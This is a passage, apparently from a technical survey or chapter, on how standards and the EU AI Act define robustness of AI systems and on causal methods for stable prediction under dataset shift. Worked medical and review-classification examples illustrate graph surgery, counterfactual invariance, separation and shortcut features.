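International standards leave the setting much vaguer. In 2022, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the specification TS 5723, which defines robustness as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". The 2022 edition of their general AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, uses "any circumstances" instead. Read literally, this is a definition no useful classifier can meet, for the reason given in the no-free-lunch argument.

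*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework, adopts the wording of TS 5723. It treats robustness as another name for generalisability and extends it to uses that nobody initially anticipated. In an unexpected setting, a robust system should minimise potential harm to people, which is a different requirement from maintaining performance and often a more sensible one. A pneumonia detector that declined to answer in hospital A would meet the harm requirement.

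The same chapter defines reliability, a related concept, as performing as required for a given time "under given conditions". In NIST's scheme, then, reliability is relative to stated conditions, and robustness extends beyond them. This makes robustness difficult to test, because no tester can sample unanticipated uses. The draft standard ISO/IEC 24029-3, on neural networks, notes a quality model that instead treats robustness as part of reliability. The draft also refers to performance under "locally varying conditions", a much narrower range than "any circumstances".

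All of these documents are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. The OECD's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists NIST's framework as non-binding. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is still the published version, but it now carries a notice that a revision is in progress. In July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, but this instruction does not concern the definition of robustness.

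### The operational design domain

A claim that a car drives itself is incomplete without the conditions in which it can do so. Makers of automated vehicles state these conditions explicitly. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its designers intend it to work, such as types of road, speeds, weather, times of day and geographical areas. One system might drive itself only on motorways, in daylight and in dry weather. SAE International, an engineering association, uses the concept in its levels of driving automation. A level 4 system needs no human driver inside its domain, and must be able to bring the vehicle to a safe state itself if it is about to leave that domain.

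The idea carries over to medicine, but a list of conditions can fail to exclude a change in confounding. Suppose the developers of the classifier that reads the mark declare a domain of adult chest X-rays, from fixed or portable scanners, in emergency or ordinary wards. Hospital A meets every condition. All four combinations of ward and mark occur both there and in the training data, and only their frequencies differ. Staff who checked the images one at a time would find nothing outside the domain, and a test that slightly varied each image would not reveal the problem either. To exclude hospital A, the developers would have to say something about how scanners relate to wards, which means describing a mechanism.

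Monitoring is a partial substitute. The framework's companion playbook, also from NIST, suggests comparing a system's performance before and after deployment. This would reveal the problem at hospital A, but only after the classifier had misdiagnosed patients there. It would reveal the problem at hospital B only if the staff tracked calibration or missed cases as well as accuracy.

### The EU AI Act

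The European Union's AI Act makes robustness a legal requirement on the design of high-risk systems. According to *Article 15*, a page of the European Commission's online guide to the Act, providers must design and develop these systems to achieve an appropriate level of robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults or inconsistencies within them or in their operating environment. The article mentions technical redundancy, such as backup plans, as one way to achieve robustness. Redundancy helps when a component breaks, but a second copy of the classifier that reads the mark would make the same mistakes in hospital A as the first.

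The European Commission's *Article 3* defines dozens of terms, but not robustness. It defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, which is the use that the provider intends, including "the specific context and conditions of use" given in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Recital 74, which appears in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 15*, connects robustness to this setting by calling for systems to have an appropriate level of robustness "in light of their intended purpose". Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but impose no duties of their own.

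On this reading, the law attaches robustness to a design in a setting that the provider describes, so the same classifier can meet or miss the requirement depending on its instructions. If the instructions specify only chest X-rays in hospitals, hospital A is within the intended purpose, and an accuracy of 26% there is a failure of robustness. If they limit use to hospitals that keep their portable scanners in the emergency ward, hospital A is outside the intended purpose.

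The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, partly because the technical standards are late. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as assessing people's creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I, which would normally include a pneumonia detector sold as a medical device. The Omnibus leaves the wording of Article 15 and the definition of intended purpose unchanged, but it allows the Commission to limit how Article 15 applies to some products where other EU law already gives equivalent protection.

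One transitional rule does depend on the design alone. Under the Omnibus, a provider that lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A provider could therefore sell an old classifier to hospital A in 2029. The classifier fails there because the setting is new, but the new setting would not by itself end the exemption.

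None of these definitions or requirements mentions causal assumptions. The closest provision, Article 10 of the AI Act, requires providers to formulate assumptions about what their data measure and represent, and to take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system. A provider can do both without considering why the mark and the disease are correlated. Article 13 requires the instructions to cover known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect robustness, and moving the scanners would be one. But a provider would have reason to list it only after discovering that the classifier relies on the mark and that the mark depends on the ward.

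## Stability when the causal graph is known

A developer who draws a causal graph before training a system can list possible changes, such as moving the scanners, without first discovering that the system relies on the mark. In 2022, Subbaswamy and colleagues built a general framework on this idea. The developer marks the arrows in the graph that may differ between environments (sources of data such as hospitals or years), then looks for a way to predict the target that does not depend on those arrows.

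### Marking the arrows that may change

Subbaswamy and colleagues call a marked arrow an unstable edge. To allow for any change in how a variable comes about, the developer marks every arrow into it. Marking only one arrow allows for a narrower change. For example, hospitals may differ in how readily a suspected infection leads to a blood test, while age affects testing in the same way everywhere. A two-headed arrow stands for a latent confounder, so the developer can include one in the graph without knowing what the confounder is. The framework puts no limit on the size of a change, because failures in fields such as medicine are serious and realistic limits are hard to specify.

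Unstable edges refine the selection diagrams that *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) uses to work out when an experimental result from one population holds in another. In these diagrams, a square node points into each variable whose mechanism may differ between the populations. Leaving out a square means assuming that the mechanism is the same in both. If every variable has a square, nothing learned in one population can be applied to the other.

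Pearl and Bareinboim give the example of a trial in Los Angeles that measures a treatment's effect and each person's language skills. New Yorkers have different language skills on average. If the only reason is that they acquire these skills at a younger age, the overall effect found in Los Angeles also holds in New York. If the reason is that New Yorkers are older, and age alters the response to treatment, the overall effect may differ. If nobody recorded age, the researcher cannot use the data to tell which explanation is right, and has to decide which difference between the cities to mark in the causal graph.

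Their method can use data from the second population. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2018) adapted selection diagrams to prediction in places that have supplied no data. The 2022 framework then marked individual arrows instead of variables.

### A test for stability

A predictive distribution is stable if it is the same in every environment that the marked graph allows. Theorem 1 of Subbaswamy and colleagues shows how to check this from the graph alone. The distribution of a target Y given some observed variables is stable if Y's mechanism is stable and no active path between those variables and Y contains an unstable edge.

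A path is any chain of arrows, whichever way they point, and it is active if it carries statistical information. Observing a variable in the middle of a path blocks the path if the variable is an intermediate step or a common cause, but opens it if the variable is a common effect. For example, when a fever has two possible causes, learning that a feverish patient does not have one of them makes the other more likely.

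In the ward example, the path from the mark to pneumonia runs through the ward, and the arrow from the ward to the mark is unstable if hospitals may move their scanners. If nobody has recorded the ward, the path is active, and the probability of pneumonia given the mark is unstable. Including the ward as an input blocks the path, which is why the classifier that uses it kept its accuracy in hospital A. That classifier failed in hospital C because pneumonia's own mechanism was different there, which violates the theorem's other condition.

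### Three operators on one graph

If the important variable is missing, or the unstable arrow comes directly from the target, the developer needs another way to disable the arrow. Subbaswamy and colleagues describe three operators that do this, each more precise than the last.

A graph with three arrows is enough to compare them. A disease influences whether a patient receives a drug, and both influence whether the patient has nausea. A system has to predict the disease from records of the drug and the nausea. Doctors prescribe the drug when they suspect the disease, and prescribing policies differ between hospitals, so the arrow from the disease to the drug is unstable.

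The numbers below come from a counterexample that Subbaswamy and colleagues adapted from Thijs van Ommen, and the medical interpretation is only an illustration. Half of the patients have the disease. Nausea affects every untreated patient with the disease, every patient without the disease who takes the drug, and half of all other patients.

Suppose the training hospital gives the drug to 90% of patients with the disease and 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 patients, 275 take the drug and have nausea, and 225 of these have the disease. Ordinary training would therefore teach the system to give such patients an 82% probability of having the disease, but in a hospital with the opposite policy the correct probability is 5%.

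At **level 1, conditioning**, the developer can only choose which recorded variables to use. Using the drug alone is unstable because the unstable arrow connects it to the disease. Using nausea alone is also unstable, because one path from the disease to nausea runs through the drug. Using both still leaves the unstable arrow active. The only stable choice is to ignore both and report 50% for everyone, but this discards the direct effect of the disease on nausea, which is the same everywhere.

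**Level 2: intervening.** The system can instead predict as if somebody had set the drug from outside, which deletes every arrow into it:

P(disease given nausea, do(drug)) ∝ P(disease) × P(nausea given disease and drug).

The sign ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. Neither factor depends on the prescribing policy, so the developer can estimate both at the training hospital. For a treated patient with nausea, the probability of disease is

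(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/3.

The formula uses the treatment that the patient received, so nobody has to change any patient's treatment. Subbaswamy and colleagues (2018) call this method graph surgery.

**Level 3 methods compute a counterfactual.** Suppose an unrecorded heart condition makes both the disease and the prescription more likely, to the same degree in every hospital. The drug then has a stable connection to the disease as well as an unstable one, and intervening removes both. A counterfactual can remove the unstable connection and keep the stable one, by computing what the prescription would have been if the disease had been absent. It can also replace a mechanism, for example by predicting as if the hospital had followed a different prescribing policy.

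Subbaswamy and Saria (2018) give a practical example in *Counterfactual Normalization*. Low blood pressure can be a sign of meningitis, but beta blockers also lower it. Who takes beta blockers depends partly on smoking, an unrecorded risk factor for meningitis. Subbaswamy and Saria estimate the drug's effect on blood pressure and subtract it, which leaves the blood pressure the patient would have had without the drug.

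They tested the method on 27,633 hospital patients, 388 of whom had a form of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They removed most of the treated patients without sepsis from the training data, which distorted the link between treatment and sepsis. On similarly distorted test data, the adjusted model scored 0.38 on area under the precision-recall curve, a combined measure of precision and recall, compared with 0.45 for an ordinary model. On undistorted data, the adjusted model scored 0.30, compared with 0.24 for the ordinary one.

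The three levels are nested, so every stable level 1 distribution can also be written as a level 2 distribution, and every level 2 distribution as a level 3 one. Higher levels keep more information but require more assumptions. Developers can always estimate a level 1 distribution from the training data, but latent confounders can make a level 2 distribution impossible to calculate from those data. Level 3 usually also requires assumptions about the form of the equations, such as that the effects of different causes add together.

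### Why intervening does not give the best worst case

A stable prediction can be inaccurate. The level 2 system gives treated patients with nausea a one-third probability of disease in every hospital, including the training hospital, where 82% of them have the disease. We can compare the levels using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for disease, 0 for no disease), so lower scores are better. The column headings give the share of patients with the disease who receive the drug, followed by the share of patients without the disease who receive it.

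| System | Reported probability for a treated patient with nausea | 90%, 10% | 50%, 50% | 10%, 90% | Worst case over all policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.82 | 0.082 | 0.343 | 0.604 | 0.669 |
| Level 1 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Level 2 | 0.33 | 0.211 | 0.167 | 0.122 | 0.222 |
| Level 3, with the best choice of policy | 0.41 | 0.172 | 0.172 | 0.172 | 0.172 |

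The last column shows the worst-case risk, the largest expected error over a stated set of distributions. A predictor that minimises this risk is minimax optimal. Level 2 uses all the stable information in the graph but is not minimax optimal here.

The reason is that the level 2 prediction is exactly what ordinary training would produce in a hospital that assigns the drug by coin toss, regardless of who has the disease (Subbaswamy and colleagues, Proposition 6). But a developer who wants the best worst-case score should train for the hospital where even the best possible system does worst. With a coin toss, the best possible score is 0.167, where lower is better. The hardest hospital gives the drug to about 59% of patients with the disease and 41% of the rest, and the best possible score there is 0.172. A system designed for that hospital scores 0.172 under every policy.

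Proposition 7 generalises the result. If one variable's mechanism can change arbitrarily, the level 3 distribution that replaces this mechanism with the one from the hardest environment is minimax optimal. The proof covers classification with a bounded loss, which is an error measure with a fixed upper limit. Which environment is hardest depends on the loss the developer chooses.

This corrected an impression the 2018 paper left when it described graph surgery as the best method for a predictor that must work in any environment without further assumptions. The paper did prove that surgery is minimax optimal in some special cases, including when the interventional distribution reduces to an ordinary conditional distribution.

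Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) showed in *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* how to recognise this last case from the graph when there are no latent confounders. The interventional distribution does not reduce to a conditional one when the target influences a changeable variable and also directly influences something downstream of that variable, as the disease influences both the drug and nausea. They also showed that, on this three-arrow graph, the level 2 system has a higher worst-case risk than one that ignores nausea for some parameter values.

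Liu and colleagues therefore estimate the worst-case risk of each set of stable variables and choose the set with the lowest. They tested this method on patients from an Alzheimer's study, predicting a score for everyday functioning from brain scans, demographics and a genetic marker. They treated seven age groups as environments, training on four and testing on the other three. The largest mean squared error in an unseen age group was 0.890 for their method, 1.069 for graph surgery and 1.399 for ordinary training. Graph surgery chose its variables by their error on held-out training data, and sets with lower held-out error tended to have higher worst-case error.

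### Worst-case and average performance

Subbaswamy and colleagues tested all three levels on records of 278,947 emergency department visits, about 2% of which involved sepsis. The models predicted sepsis from age, sex, vital signs and blood lactate. Doctors did not order a lactate test in 89% of visits, and whether they ordered one was itself a clue to sepsis. In the graph, demographics and sepsis influence the decision to order the test, and the arrow from sepsis to that decision is unstable.

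The experiment was semi-synthetic, with real patients but simulated hospitals. The researchers estimated how the chance of a lactate order depended on sepsis and demographics. They then set the strength of the link between sepsis and lactate orders to 100 different values, and reweighted the test patients to match each resulting policy. For example, a patient whose combination of sepsis and testing would be twice as common under the new policy counted twice as much. In a second experiment, they also varied the influence of demographics.

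They compared an ordinary logistic regression with one model from each level. The level 1 model did not use the lactate results or whether anyone had ordered the test. The level 2 model used both but was trained on data reweighted to remove the influence of sepsis and demographics on ordering. Training for the level 3 model alternated between finding the ordering policy under which the model performed worst and adjusting the model to perform better under that policy.

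All three stable models beat the ordinary one when the link between sepsis and testing had changed enough. The level 3 model had the lowest worst-case Brier score, and its score barely changed across policies. But its worst case was only slightly better than the level 2 model's, and the level 2 model improved noticeably under some policies where the level 3 model did not. The level 3 model also did worse than the level 2 model under log loss, an unbounded measure that heavily penalises confident mistakes. The researchers concluded that level 2 might be preferable on average for these data. The nausea example shows the same trade-off on a small scale, since level 2 averages 0.167 over all prescribing policies and level 3 averages 0.172.

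The simulated policies followed the causal graph assumed in the models, so the experiment shows what happens when that graph is correct. It is not evidence that real hospitals differ only in this way.

*A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019), which presents an earlier version of the framework, includes a comparison on real data that did not require a graph. The task was to predict hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, training on one season and testing on the other three. One model used all the weather variables, and the other used only humidity and wind speed, which an algorithm had picked out as stable. The stable model had a higher average squared error in the new seasons (58, compared with 51), but it was the safer choice because its errors varied over a range of 35, compared with 105 for the model using all the variables.

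### Naming the changes or sampling them

Subbaswamy and colleagues call methods like theirs declarative, because the user states which changes the system must withstand. Imperative methods take data from many environments and search automatically for a relationship that holds in all of them. A well-known example is invariant risk minimisation, which looks for a representation of the data for which the same predictor is best in every environment.

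A declarative method guarantees stable predictions in a hospital that differs from the training data only in the marked mechanisms, however large the difference. The developer can state these conditions in the instructions for use. An imperative method typically guarantees good worst-case performance in hospitals that resemble a mixture of the training hospitals. The method requires no causal expertise, but the buyer may be unable to tell whether a particular hospital resembles such a mixture.

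*I-SPEC* (Subbaswamy and Saria, 2020) illustrates the problem with chest X-rays. If the training hospitals use different equipment but the same imaging protocols, an imperative method may find a relationship that holds when equipment changes but not when protocols change, and its developers would not know this. The system may then misdiagnose patients without warning at a hospital with different protocols.

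Imperative methods also tend to protect against every difference they detect, including some that should affect the prediction. If hospitals treat patients differently, for example, the same test result may indicate a different risk at each one. A declarative method lets the developer use that difference while ignoring differences in administrative routine.

### When the graph is wrong

The main objection to the framework is that developers seldom know the causal graph, and the guarantee can fail if they omit an arrow or fail to mark one that changes. Suppose another hospital gives an anti-sickness tablet to everyone who takes the drug, so that no treated patient has nausea. This changes the arrow from the drug to nausea, which the developer had left unmarked. In the training data, every treated patient without nausea had the disease, so the level 2 and level 3 systems now assign every treated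 patient a disease probability of 1. If the hospital prescribes the drug by coin toss, the level 3 system's Brier score is 0.336, almost twice its supposed worst case of 0.172, while the level 1 system still scores 0.25. The higher levels perform better when the graph is right because they rely on more of it, but this also means that errors in the graph can harm them more.

An early test on real data shows that the benefit can be uncertain when researchers have to guess the graph. In 2018, Subbaswamy and colleagues drew a plausible graph for the bicycle data and compared graph surgery with ordinary regression eight times, each time testing on a season left out of training. Surgery had a lower error in only four of the comparisons, and in one of those the difference was negligible.

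Subbaswamy and colleagues accept that the framework's primary limitation is its reliance on a known graph. They propose learning what they can about the graph from data, using algorithms that test which variables are independent of each other and return a set of graphs that fit the results equally well. The developer can then find a stable model for each graph, though choosing between the models would require data from a new environment. Alternatively, the developer can look for a single distribution that is stable in every graph in the set. The developer then doesn't need to know which of those graphs is correct, but the set must still contain the true graph, and the developer must still mark the right mechanisms.

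Subbaswamy and Saria tried the second approach on predicting deaths among 24,787 intensive care patients from three hospitals. To create a known problem, they added an artificial variable for the time of day of laboratory tests. Deaths were associated with morning tests at the first hospital and night tests at the third, and were unrelated to timing at the second. Their algorithm identified 12 variables whose mechanisms might differ between the hospitals. Subbaswamy and Saria chose to protect against changes in only two, the time of the tests and the type of admission, because they thought differences in patients' physiology should affect the predictions.

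They trained three models at the first hospital and scored them by AUC:

| Model | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, using all variables | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Protected against all 12 possible changes | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Protected against the two chosen changes | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.82 |

Protecting against everything reduced accuracy far more than the planted change did. The selective model did best at both new hospitals, but only by 0.01 and 0.02. The test was also easier than a real deployment, because the researchers had learned the graph from pooled data from all three hospitals, including the two they treated as new.

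## Predictions that ignore a spurious attribute

A developer can draw a causal graph for a dozen clinical variables, but not for the text of a film review, because nobody can list everything that influences its wording. It is easier to name one attribute that should not matter and require predictions to ignore it. Testers do this informally when they change "Mexican" to "Indian" in a restaurant review and check that the predicted opinion stays the same. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) formally defines the property that such tests check.

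Let X be the input, f the predictor and Z the attribute to ignore (not the ward, as in the ward example). Write X(z) for the input we would have seen if Z had been z and all else had stayed fixed. The predictor is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

This must hold for each input, not just on average. If Z is the type of scanner, a patient's prediction must be the same whether the image came from a portable or a fixed scanner.

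Ordinary data cannot confirm this invariance, because they contain the image from one scanner but not the image the other would have produced. Editing can sometimes produce the missing version, but there is no general way to reverse the sentiment of a review without changing anything else. Veitch and colleagues therefore looked for consequences of invariance that can be checked in ordinary data.

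### A test for each causal structure

An invariant predictor can use only the part of the input that the spurious attribute Z does not influence. Veitch and colleagues don't need to know what that part is. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) still divides inputs in this way. The causal graph determines how that part relates to Z in the data, and therefore how an invariant predictor must behave.

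In the anti-causal structure, the target Y influences the input X. Suppose pneumonia (Y) causes a shadow on the lung, portable scanners leave a mark on the image, and both pneumonia and portable scanners are more common in the emergency ward. The only path between the shadow and the scanner type (Z) is shadow ← pneumonia ← ward → scanner, and conditioning on pneumonia blocks it. An invariant predictor therefore satisfies f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, which means that its predictions are independent of the scanner type among patients with pneumonia and among patients without it.

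Now suppose the input influences the target, as when a program predicts from a review's text whether readers will vote it helpful. The attribute Z is sentiment. Book reviews are more positive than reviews of other products and also attract more votes, so product type is a confounder. The path from a review's level of detail to its sentiment is detail → votes ← product type → sentiment. Votes are a common effect of detail and product type, so this path is blocked unless we condition on votes. The test is therefore f(X) ⊥ Z, which requires predictions to have the same distribution for positive and negative reviews overall.

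Selecting which reviews enter the dataset changes the test. Suppose there is no confounder, but the dataset includes negative reviews only if readers found them helpful. If half of all reviews are detailed, and readers find 70% of the detailed ones and 30% of the others helpful, then 70% of the negative reviews in the dataset are detailed, compared with 50% of the positive ones. Among helpful reviews, 70% of both the negative and the positive ones are detailed, so the test is again f(X) ⊥ Z | Y.

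The selection case also requires the association to be purely spurious, meaning that, once Z is known, the part of the input that Z doesn't influence contains all the input's information about Y. If enthusiasm made reviews longer and length attracted votes, votes would be a common effect of sentiment and detail, and conditioning on votes would link sentiment and detail.

### Why the wrong test does damage

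Suppose that half of all patients have pneumonia, and that 74% of patients with pneumonia and 26% of the others are scanned on portable machines. Suppose also that the shadow appears on 80% of images with pneumonia and 10% of images without it. A classifier that flags every image with the shadow ignores the scanner, but it still flags 62% of images from portable machines and 28% of images from fixed ones, because patients scanned on portable machines are more likely to have pneumonia.

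Training that forces these overall rates to match would penalise this classifier. The classifier could comply by ignoring just over half of the shadows on portable images, but this would reduce the share of pneumonia cases it catches there from 80% to about 37%. It would also have to detect the scanner, which the definition forbids.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose a review has a 10% chance of being voted helpful, plus 40 percentage points if it is detailed and another 40 if it is about a book. Half of the reviews are detailed and half are about books, independently. All the book reviews are positive and all the others are negative. A predictor that uses only detail is invariant to sentiment. But among helpful reviews, 83% of the negative ones are detailed, compared with 64% of the positive ones, because a negative review is never about a book and so is rarely voted helpful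 unless it is detailed. A penalty on that difference would push the predictor away from using detail, even though detail is the only feature it should use.

### Experiments on reviews

Veitch and colleagues added penalties when training BERT, an early language model. The marginal penalty measures how much the distribution of predictions differs between values of Z overall, and the conditional penalty measures the same difference among examples with the same value of Y.

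In one experiment, the model predicted the scores of Amazon clothing reviews. This task is anti-causal because reviewers write to explain their score. The researchers added a spurious attribute by altering the spelling of "the" and "a" according to a variable that matched the score in 30% of the training reviews. They then switched the spelling and counted how often the predicted label changed. The lowest rate was 1.4% with the conditional penalty and 2.8% with the marginal one. The conditional penalty had little effect on accuracy, but a strong marginal penalty reduced it.

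The researchers also used sentiment as the attribute, with the star rating as its proxy, and swapped positive adjectives for negative ones. The penalty that matched the causal structure made predictions less sensitive to the swap. On an anti-causal task, predicting whether a product had the tag "Clothing", the marginal penalty made predictions more sensitive to it.

To test robustness, the researchers trained models on data where the target matched sentiment in 30% of cases, then tested them on data where this share rose to as much as 80%. The accuracy of ordinary models fell sharply, and on the helpfulness task it was worse than chance at 80%. Models with the matching penalty did better than ordinary models when the share changed, but somewhat worse when it stayed at 30%.

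The researchers also tested a confound that occurred naturally in the data. In a dataset of sentence pairs, annotators often used words such as "not" when asked to write a contradiction. The conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on the combination of label and negation where accuracy was lowest, but slightly reduced overall accuracy. The marginal penalty brought no improvement.

These results support the claim that the penalty has to match the causal structure. They are weaker evidence that developers can identify the structure, because the researchers chose tasks where it was fairly clear. Tools don't always check which structure applies. *ShortKit-ML*, a toolkit for medical imaging, treats any dependence on the attribute that remains after conditioning on the label as a sign of a shortcut. This test suits the anti-causal structure, but in the book review example it would flag the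 predictor that correctly relies on detail.

### What invariance guarantees under shift

Veitch and colleagues consider new settings with the same causal graph and the same overall rate of Y as the training data, where only the confounder's distribution or the selection rule differs. Under the conditions below, the invariant predictor with the lowest expected error in the training setting also has the lowest error among invariant predictors in the new setting.

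| Structure | Test | Further conditions for the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal | f(X) ⊥ Z given Y | None |
| Causal, with selection only | f(X) ⊥ Z given Y | The association is purely spurious |
| Causal, with confounding only | f(X) ⊥ Z | The association is purely spurious, and the effects of the input and the confounder on Y add together |

The last condition rules out cases where, for instance, detail increases votes for book reviews but reduces them for shoe reviews. In such cases, a new mix of products could reverse the overall relationship between detail and votes.

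The guarantee applies only to comparisons among invariant predictors. An invariant predictor is not always minimax optimal, because it discards anything Z influences, even if that information would help in every setting. It is minimax optimal if the conditions in the table hold, the association is purely spurious, and each value of Z occurs with more than one value of Y.

Keeping the rate of Y fixed is a severe restriction in medicine. It excludes moving a model between Mount Sinai and the NIH, whose shares of images labelled with pneumonia differed by a factor of almost 30. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), which applies the theory to provenance shift (a change in how the label depends on the source of the data), finds that the predictor's error still depends on how common each label is.

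### Independence without invariance

A predictor can pass the right test without being invariant. Suppose every image shows the patient's record number, and a classifier flags odd-numbered images from portable scanners and even-numbered images from fixed ones. It flags half of the images from each type of scanner, whether or not the patients are ill, so it passes both tests. But changing the scanner type would reverse every prediction.

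Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove that no set of independences limits how often a change in Z would alter a yes-or-no prediction. They also prove that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, an invariant predictor can use only variables that Z does not influence, so if Z influences every variable, only a constant prediction is invariant.

"Almost all" has a technical meaning here, and engineered systems may well be exceptions. For example, a scanner that inverts an image's colours changes every pixel, but software can reverse the inversion exactly. The result about independence is harder to avoid. Veitch and colleagues acknowledged the gap. Their evidence that it is often small in practice comes from altering texts directly.

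A weaker definition requires only that the distribution of predictions stay the same when Z changes. The classifier that uses record numbers meets this definition. *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (2025) compares such definitions and gives a way to measure counterfactual invariance in an already trained model.

### Separation, a fairness criterion

If Z is a protected attribute such as sex, both tests are familiar fairness criteria. Demographic parity requires f(X) ⊥ Z, while separation requires f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, meaning that predictions do not depend on the attribute among people with the same true outcome.

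*Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction* (Makar and D'Amour, 2022) shows that separation provides a form of robustness in the anti-causal structure. The paper lets the link between attribute and outcome vary while keeping the rate of the outcome fixed. Overall error is then a weighted average of the errors for each combination of attribute and outcome, and only the weights change. Separation makes the error the same for both sexes among people with pneumonia, and likewise among healthy people, so the new weights have no effect. The argument does not require knowing what a man's X-ray would have looked like if he had been a woman.

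Conversely, the best predictor whose error stays constant under these shifts satisfies separation if the features the disease affects can be recovered from the image. It violates demographic parity whenever sex and disease are correlated. It is usually less accurate than an unconstrained predictor under training conditions, so whether fairness reduces accuracy depends on the conditions under which one measures it.

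Makar and D'Amour tested this on 21,232 chest X-ray studies. In their training data, 90% of the patients with pneumonia were women and 90% of the healthy patients were men. An ordinary network did best under training conditions, but its performance fell quickly as the association between sex and pneumonia weakened or reversed. The marginal penalty led the network to use sex in the opposite direction, as expected from the scanner example.

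The conditional penalty should have removed the dependence on sex, but some remained because splitting each small batch of training images by diagnosis left too few in each group for reliable estimates. *Causally motivated shortcut removal using auxiliary labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that did better. It reweights the images to mimic data in which sex and pneumonia are unrelated, then applies a marginal penalty.

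Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, go further and identify structures in which a group fairness criterion is equivalent to counterfactual invariance. They avoid the problem raised by Fawkes and Evans by assuming that no causal effects cancel exactly. This assumption may be reasonable for effects in nature but is less safe for a trained predictor, because a penalty on group differences favors any cancellation that makes the groups match.

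### Balancing the data instead

A simpler remedy is to reweight or resample the training data until Y and Z are independent. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, found that its success also depends on the causal graph. They tested models on data without the spurious association:

| Task | Training data | Accuracy | Accuracy in the worst group |
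|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with coloured noise (anti-causal) | Confounded | 0.717 | 0.380 |
| The same | Balanced | 0.880 | 0.836 |
| The same, with a second confounder | Balanced | 0.647 | 0.555 |
| Digits where the colour depends on both Y and Z | Balanced | 0.672 | 0.000 |
| Helpfulness of reviews (causal) | Balanced | 0.583 | 0.399 |

Balancing worked well only in the simple anti-causal case. On the helpfulness task, it made accuracy stable but low. A model trained without balancing Y against Z reached an accuracy of 0.658 on its own training distribution, compared with 0.574 for the balanced model.

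Balancing differs from removing an arrow from the graph because it can link attributes that were independent. In the example with book reviews, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones are detailed. After balancing, 40% of the positive reviews and 60% of the negative ones are detailed, because the weights depend on votes, which detail influences. The marginal penalty was correct for the original data, but adding it after balancing would discourage the use of detail, which is now linked to sentiment.

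### Which features are spurious?

All these methods require someone to decide first that Z should not matter. *A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction* (Bellamy, Hernán and Beam, 2022) offers a way to make that decision by defining a shortcut feature as one connected to the target by at least one open path that is not conserved between training and deployment.

Bellamy and colleagues give the example of a model that detects COVID-19 from chest X-rays at four hospitals. Infection influences which hospital admits a patient, and the hospital determines the watermark on the image. A fifth hospital uses no watermark, so the path from infection to the watermark disappears there, while the path from infection to cloudy areas on the lung remains. The watermark is therefore a shortcut for a model intended for the fifth hospital, but not for one that stays at the original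 four under unchanged conditions. Bellamy and colleagues state that whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the deployment settings under consideration. They do not define "conserved" quantitatively.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) finds that the field still has no unified formal definition of a shortcut. In its summary, the causal view treats shortcuts as non-causal correlations, but this doesn't fit the watermark, which is an indirect effect of infection. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) instead defines a shortcut as an unintended solution that performs well on the training data. Applying this definition requires knowing what the developer intended, rather than where the model will be used.

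Correlations alone cannot show which features are spurious. Eisenstein (2022) demonstrates this in *Informativeness and Invariance*, which responds to a proposal to treat every correlation between a single word and the label as spurious. The paper uses a toy grammar for restaurant reviews. Suppose half of the reviews are about pizza and half about sushi, and 80% of the pizza reviews are positive but only 20% of the sushi reviews are. The word "pizza" then predicts a positive review, but replacing it with "sushi" doesn't change the review's sentiment.

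The reverse can also happen. Suppose these four endings are equally common:

| Ending | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| was delicious | Positive |
| wasn't disappointing | Positive |
| was disappointing | Negative |
| wasn't delicious | Negative |

Neither the verb nor the adjective predicts the sentiment on its own, since each appears equally often in positive and negative reviews. But changing either one reverses the sentiment. A developer who looked only for correlated words would miss both. This developer might correctly remove "pizza", but in less balanced data might remove "delicious", which would be a mistake because it affects the sentiment.

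Eisenstein concludes that identifying harmful correlations requires knowledge of the task. Even the causal direction between text and label can be unclear. The text is an effect of the label if the writer had a sentiment in mind before writing, but a cause of it if an annotator assigned the label after reading the text. The direction can determine which of Veitch and colleagues' penalties is correct.

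### When the attribute causes the outcome

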